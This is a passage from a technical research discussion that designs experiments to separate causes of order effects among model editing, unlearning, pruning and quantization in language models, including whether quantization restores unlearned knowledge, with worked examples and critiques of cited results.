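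Experimenters should also repeat the search for settings on the compressed model, using the same number of trials and choosing the best settings on a separate set of questions. This would show whether RMU's weaker results there come from poor settings. They should also record the search clearly. Kolbeinsson and colleagues list four learning rates they searched for gradient ascent and gradient difference, but the rate they selected, 0.00005, isn't one of them.

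Experimenters should save the model after every step and measure its weights, activations and behavior. They can merge any LoRA matrices into the weights, then measure the distance between the final models produced by the two orders. They can also compare hidden states separately on edited facts, forget-set text and unrelated text. Behavioral tests should cover general ability as well as the targeted scores. When compression comes last, testing the model just before it would show whether an intervention failed at once or succeeded until compression undid it.

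### Reusing the edit and the mask

With Wanda, an experimenter can separate the effect of a changed edit from the effect of a changed mask. Let W be the original weights, D the change that an edit makes to them, and mask(·) the function that sets to zero the weights Wanda removes from the original model. The experimenter stores D and this mask.

If both orders use the stored edit and the stored mask, then

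mask(W + D) = mask(mask(W) + D)

In either order, a weight that the mask keeps ends at its original value plus the edit, and a weight it removes ends at zero. The order effect must therefore be exactly zero in the weights and in every test score.

The experimenter then recomputes only the edit, only the mask, or both. Recomputing the edit means making a new edit on the pruned model in the prune-first order. Recomputing the mask means choosing the final mask in each order from the weights at that point.

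For example, take a row with weights 2.0, 1.0 and 0.9, each with an input of 1, so the output is 3.9. An edit has to raise the output to 4.9, and it splits the required increase 10%, 10% and 80% across the three weights. Wanda has to remove one weight, and in the original row it removes the 0.9.

| Edit | Mask | Output, edit first | Output, prune first | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reused | Reused | 3.20 | 3.20 | 0 |
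| Recomputed | Reused | 3.20 | 3.38 | +0.18 |
| Reused | Recomputed | 3.80 | 3.20 | −0.60 |
| Recomputed | Recomputed | 3.80 | 3.71 | −0.09 |

An ordinary order test measures only the last row, where the gap is small. The other rows show that this small gap hides two larger effects in opposite directions. Recomputing the edit favors pruning first by 0.18, and recomputing the mask favors editing first by 0.60. The remaining part comes from their combination:

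−0.09 − 0.18 − (−0.60) = +0.33

In this case, the new edit is large enough to change which weight the final pruning removes. The calculation works only with signed differences, so it can't use order sensitivity, which drops the sign.

On Llama-3 8B, fine-tuning moves the weights so little that the mask should hardly change. Nearly all of the order gap should therefore appear when only the edit is recomputed. If it appeared when only the mask is recomputed, the explanation based on surviving weights would be wrong for these edits. LoRA makes larger changes, so recomputing the edit and recomputing the mask could both matter. If most of MEMIT's change is in weights that Wanda removes, recomputing the edit should have only a small effect.

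The main confound is random variation in the edit. Two runs of the same editor on the same model may produce different changes, and this variation would look like an effect of pruning. Running the edit twice on the original model with different seeds would measure this variation.

The same test works with RMU in place of the edit. If a stored RMU change works equally well in both orders when the mask is recomputed, RMU's weaker results on pruned models must come from RMU making a different change on a pruned model than on an unpruned one, not from the second round of pruning.

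### Why quantization has no such zero

The zero depends on two properties of pruning with a fixed mask. Pruning twice gives the same result as pruning once, and pruning a sum gives the same result as pruning each part and adding them:

mask(mask(W) + D) = mask(W) + mask(D) = mask(W + D)

SparseGPT also has both properties if it reuses the mask and the input statistics, because its corrections are proportional to the weights it removes.

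Rounding to a fixed set of values has only the first property. The two orders can therefore give different models even if an experimenter reuses the same edit and quantization settings, as in the earlier example of a weight of 0.4 and an edit of 0.3. That difference measures the effect of rounding alone. Recomputing only the edit, or only the settings, would then show how much each one adds.

An experimenter could repeat the second round of 3-bit AWQ with the first round's scales and ranges. This could partly explain how tiny fine-tuning edits made between the two rounds survived the second. If the edits still worked, the experimenter could restore the original values of any parts that AWQ doesn't round and test again. If the edits failed, new scales or ranges must have helped them survive originally.

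A second round of GPTQ with the same allowed values and no edit should change nothing, because GPTQ corrects only rounding errors. If perplexity still changed, the likely cause would be a software fault. If it changed only when GPTQ recalculated the range, the new range would be the cause.

### Shared weights or shared keys

An experimenter can separate the effects of overlapping parameters from those of shared representations by making two edits to one matrix and limiting which weights each edit may change. The two sets of weights could be identical, half shared or entirely separate, with each set the same size in every condition.

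In the linear model of fact editing, whether two edits share weights makes no difference once key overlap is held fixed. For example, a row of four weights starts at zero and should return 1 for each of two facts, with keys k₁ = (1, 1, 1, 1) and k₂ = (1, 0, 1, 0). Edit 1 may change only the first two weights, while edit 2 may change either the same two or the last two. Each edit changes its permitted weights in proportion to its key.

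| Weights for edit 2 | Order | Final weights | Output for k₁ | Output for k₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same two | Edit 1 first | (1, 0.5, 0, 0) | 1.5 | 1 |
| Same two | Edit 2 first | (1, 0, 0, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| Other two | Edit 1 first | (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0) | 1.5 | 1 |
| Other two | Edit 2 first | (0, 0, 1, 0) | 1 | 1 |

The order gap for k₁ is 0.5 in both cases. Putting the edits in separate weights doesn't reduce it, because each edit still changes the output for the other fact's key.

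In a real model, the experimenter would measure the signed order gap in the probability of each new answer. As the two edits share fewer weights, the gap should shrink if overwriting causes it and stay about the same if shared keys do. In the reverse test, both edits can change the whole matrix, and the experimenter chooses pairs of facts with low, medium and high key overlap. The gap should grow with key overlap if shared representations matter, and stay flat if only shared weights do.

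The main confound is that restricting which weights an edit may change can also change the effective overlap between keys. The keys (1, 1) and (1, −1) are orthogonal, but an edit to only the first weight shifts the output for both by the same amount, because both have a 1 there. The experimenter therefore has to calculate the overlap on the permitted weights and match it across conditions.

### Rounding or random noise

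When quantization restores forgotten knowledge, rounding may have erased the unlearning update, or unlearning may have left the model so fragile that any disturbance of that size would restore the knowledge. Adding random noise of the same size as the rounding error can help tell these explanations apart, because it disturbs the weights but leaves the update in place. If the noise also restores the knowledge, that supports the fragility explanation.

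An even closer control uses the original model's own rounding errors. Let θ be the original weights, θ′ the weights after unlearning, and Q the quantizer. The model

Q(θ) + (θ′ − θ)

has the same rounding errors as the quantized original plus the complete unlearning update. The experiment would compare these models:

| Model | Expected if rounding erases the update | Expected if the model is fragile |
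|---|---|---|
| Quantized after unlearning, Q(θ′) | Knowledge returns | Knowledge returns |
| Unlearned, plus random noise | Stays hidden | Knowledge returns |
| Quantized original, plus the full update | Stays hidden | Knowledge returns |

The experiment measures how much forget-set scores rise, along with general ability. A model that never learned the forget set should receive the same noise and rounding. If its scores rise just as much, the unlearned model's gain doesn't come from knowledge that unlearning left behind.

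The noise has to match the size of the rounding error within each block of weights, because the quantization step varies between blocks. Otherwise the noise could disturb sensitive layers more than quantization does. Plain rounding is a better place to start than GPTQ, because GPTQ's corrections make the errors partly cancel in a layer's output, and noise matched only in size wouldn't reproduce that.

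Experimenters should measure this error directly. *DurableUn* puts it at about 3% of the weight vector's length for 4-bit rounding with one step per row, and one-seventeenth of that at 8 bits. The 4-bit figure looks too low. In a row of 4,096 normally distributed weights, the largest is usually almost four standard deviations from zero. The step is then more than half a standard deviation, and the error is about 15% of the vector's length. An experimenter who used the 3% figure would add too little noise and might wrongly conclude that noise is harmless.

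*Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) tested both quantization and random noise on language models with 60 million weights. Training with SAM, which favors flatter solutions, consistently reduced the rise in loss from 4-bit quantization, by a factor of two to three in the models trained on the most text. The same pattern held for random noise. Flatness can therefore protect a model from rounding as well as noise, but these models had not gone through unlearning, so the result doesn't show what restores forgotten knowledge.

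*Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* (2026) comes closer. It reports that unlearning with a flatter forget loss holds up better under 4-bit quantization. On the NEWS articles, the method widened the gap between retained and forgotten knowledge by up to 8% compared with SURE, which uses a high learning rate. The paper attributes the improvement to quantization leaving the weights within a nearby region of low loss, which fits the fragility explanation better than the lost-updates one. But a new training method can change the size and direction of the updates as well as flatness. Separating these causes would require comparing quantization with added noise on the same unlearned models.

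Sadhu and colleagues look inside the model for traces of hidden knowledge. They estimate how much each connection contributes to the model's answers on the forget set, then measure how much these contributions change after unlearning. A value near zero suggests that the original pathway is intact, and a value near 1 suggests that unlearning dismantled it. However, general damage also raises the value, so the measure can supplement a recovery test but not replace it. On Llama 3.1 8B, the unlearning method SimNPO scored 1.43 for hazardous biology, higher than any other method, while MMLU accuracy fell from 0.60 to 0.30.

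### Changing the size of the update

If rounding erases updates because they are small, the ratio of update size to quantization step should determine how much knowledge returns. An experimenter can test this on one unlearned model by multiplying its update by different amounts:

θ + c(θ′ − θ)

with c set to 1, 2 or 4, for example, and then quantizing the result with different step sizes. Doubling both the update and the step leaves their ratio unchanged, so the share of the forgetting that survives should stay about the same. If the amount of recovered knowledge depended only on the step, the size of the disturbance would be a better explanation.

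The experiment measures the share of weights that round differently after unlearning and the share of the forgetting that remains after quantization. The main confound is that a larger update also changes the model more before quantization, so the model may forget more or lose general ability. Each quantized model therefore needs a full-precision version with the same c for comparison.

Raising the learning rate is a less precise way to enlarge the update, because it may also lead to a flatter solution. *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* found that higher learning rates in the original training reduced damage from 4-bit quantization, even at ten times the rate that was best for the model before quantization. A similar effect during unlearning could make the size of the update look more important than it is.

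Sadhu and colleagues ran an experiment close to the scaling test. For the existing methods they examined, the average update was 47 to 828 times smaller than one step of the 4-bit NF4 format. Their own method, MANSU, restricts unlearning to the ten MLP layers that contribute most to the forget-set answers. After training, it enlarges every change in those layers that is smaller than one step to one step. They then removed or replaced parts of the method. The table gives accuracy on WMDP's biology questions for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which scored 0.763 before unlearning.

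| Version | Accuracy before rounding | Change after rounding | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.430 | −0.040 | 0.573 |
| Without enlarging small changes | 0.513 | −0.008 | 0.471 |
| Without protecting important retained weights | 0.451 | −0.019 | 0.449 |
| Random selection of the same size | 0.500 | −0.024 | 0.470 |
| Least relevant parts | 0.551 | +0.028 | 0.451 |
| Whole model, small changes enlarged | 0.697 | +0.013 | 0.443 |

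Enlarging the changes made rounding deepen the forgetting, but knowledge didn't return without enlargement either. The results therefore support a weaker claim than Sadhu and colleagues' conclusion that enlargement is what makes the forgetting survive. If rounding had erased the smaller changes, accuracy without enlargement should have risen from 0.513 towards 0.763, but it fell slightly. It rose by only 0.004 on the chemistry questions and 0.003 on the cybersecurity questions.

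Large changes aren't enough for unlearning to survive rounding either. The last two versions in the table also enlarged small changes, but rounding restored a little of what they had unlearned. For the version covering the whole model, Sadhu and colleagues attribute this to changes with opposite signs that cancel each other. This is plausible and agrees with the earlier calculation about the alignment of small changes.

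MANSU enlarges the changes only after training ends, so leaving out that step should keep the model closer to the original. But MMLU was 0.10 lower without it, so the two runs being compared probably differed in something else as well. Repeating both from the same saved model would remove this confound.

The guarantee may also fail because NF4 spaces its allowed values unevenly. The method defines a step as the narrowest distance between them, so a change of one step may not move a weight to a new value where the distances are wider. The software also approximates the step, and is accurate only to within a factor of about ten. Directly counting the weights that round differently would show how often the enlargement works.

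*Forgetting Only What Matters* (2026) reports such a count, but its published figures measure how far weights moved rather than whether they rounded to different values. Of the weights updated in Llama 3.2 1B, 0.7% moved by at least half a 4-bit step under gradient difference and 0.9% under NPO with a retain loss. Mishra and Mehreen compared the rounded values, but used a much larger step than practical 4-bit methods do.

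Recovery also varies more between models than a simple size rule would predict. In Sadhu and colleagues' results, SimNPO's forgetting of cybersecurity knowledge mostly survived rounding on Llama 3.1 8B, where accuracy rose by 0.007. On Qwen3 8B, accuracy rose by 0.133, well above the paper's abstract's figure of 0.05 for the largest recovery with gradient-based methods. *LLM Unlearning via Neural Activation Redirection* (2025) tested a method that redirects a model's activations on forget-set text. Rounding to 4 bits left the forgetting unchanged on Gemma 7B, strengthened it on Qwen2 7B, and restored only a little of the forgotten knowledge on Llama 2 7B. A scaling test would therefore need at least two models.

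### Facts inside and outside the unlearned subject

If shared representations cause order effects, unlearning should damage earlier edits about related subjects more than edits about unrelated ones. Invented people, like the authors in TOFU, make this easier to test because the experimenter controls all the training data about them. One could unlearn facts about an author's books and edit three kinds of fact: the same author's birthplace, another author's birthplace, and a fact about sport. Each kind of edit would be made before unlearning in one run and after it in another, with the same editor and unlearning method.

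The experiment measures how much the order gap differs between groups. Suppose the success rate for edits to the same author is 0.55 higher when they come second, and the rate for sports edits is 0.40 higher. Relatedness then accounts for 0.15 of the same-author gap, and the other 0.40 affects unrelated facts too. If shared representations cause the gap, it should be largest for the same author, since two facts about one subject can have identical keys, and smallest for sport. If general damage causes it, all three groups should have similar gaps.

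The experiment should also measure how much unlearned knowledge returns when the edits are made after unlearning. If edits about the same author restore more of it than sports edits of the same size, shared representations are a likely reason. If all edits restore about the same amount, the suppression is probably fragile in general.

The retain set is the main confound. If it contains the author's original birthplace, training on it will teach the model the old answer again and undo the edit. If the forget set contains the birthplace, unlearning may remove the new answer as intended. Both sets should therefore exclude the edited facts. The groups also need similar answer lengths and edit success before unlearning, because edits that barely work are easier to destroy.

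### Why a correlation would not be enough

A correlation between overlap and order gaps across many pairs of interventions would not show that overlap causes the gaps, because a stronger intervention can increase both. For example, Kolbeinsson and colleagues used a learning rate 500 times higher for LoRA than for fine-tuning. A higher rate moves more weights far enough to count as changed, which raises the measured overlap. It also disturbs the rest of the model more, which could widen the order gap even if sharing weights did no harm.

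Researchers can at least roughly match the strength of different changes by extending the measure from *Prune-then-Quantize or Quantize-then-Prune?* to editing and unlearning, and comparing only settings that cause similar damage on their own.

Comparing methods also gives fewer independent results than there are pairs. The six pairs that combine an editing method with gradient difference or RMU use only five methods, so anything unusual about gradient difference affects half of the pairs. Even if all six were independent, a correlation would have to exceed 0.81 to be significant at the 5% level.

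The order of interventions can also affect how much the weights they change overlap. An edit changes the gradients that later unlearning follows, so unlearning may change different weights than it would have in the original model. If researchers measure overlap only after both interventions, they may mistake overlap produced by the order for the reason order matters.

Stronger evidence would come from assigning the overlap at random, before either intervention runs, and checking whether the gap changes with it. Changing the overlap between an edit and unlearning should also affect that edit more than unrelated edits of equal strength.

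If gradient difference applied to later layers has damaged a MEMIT edit, an experimenter could remove only the part of the unlearning change that acts on the edited facts' activations. If the edit then worked again while the hazardous knowledge stayed suppressed, the directions shared by the two changes very probably caused the damage. Removing an equally large part of the unlearning change along the same number of random directions should not restore the edit.
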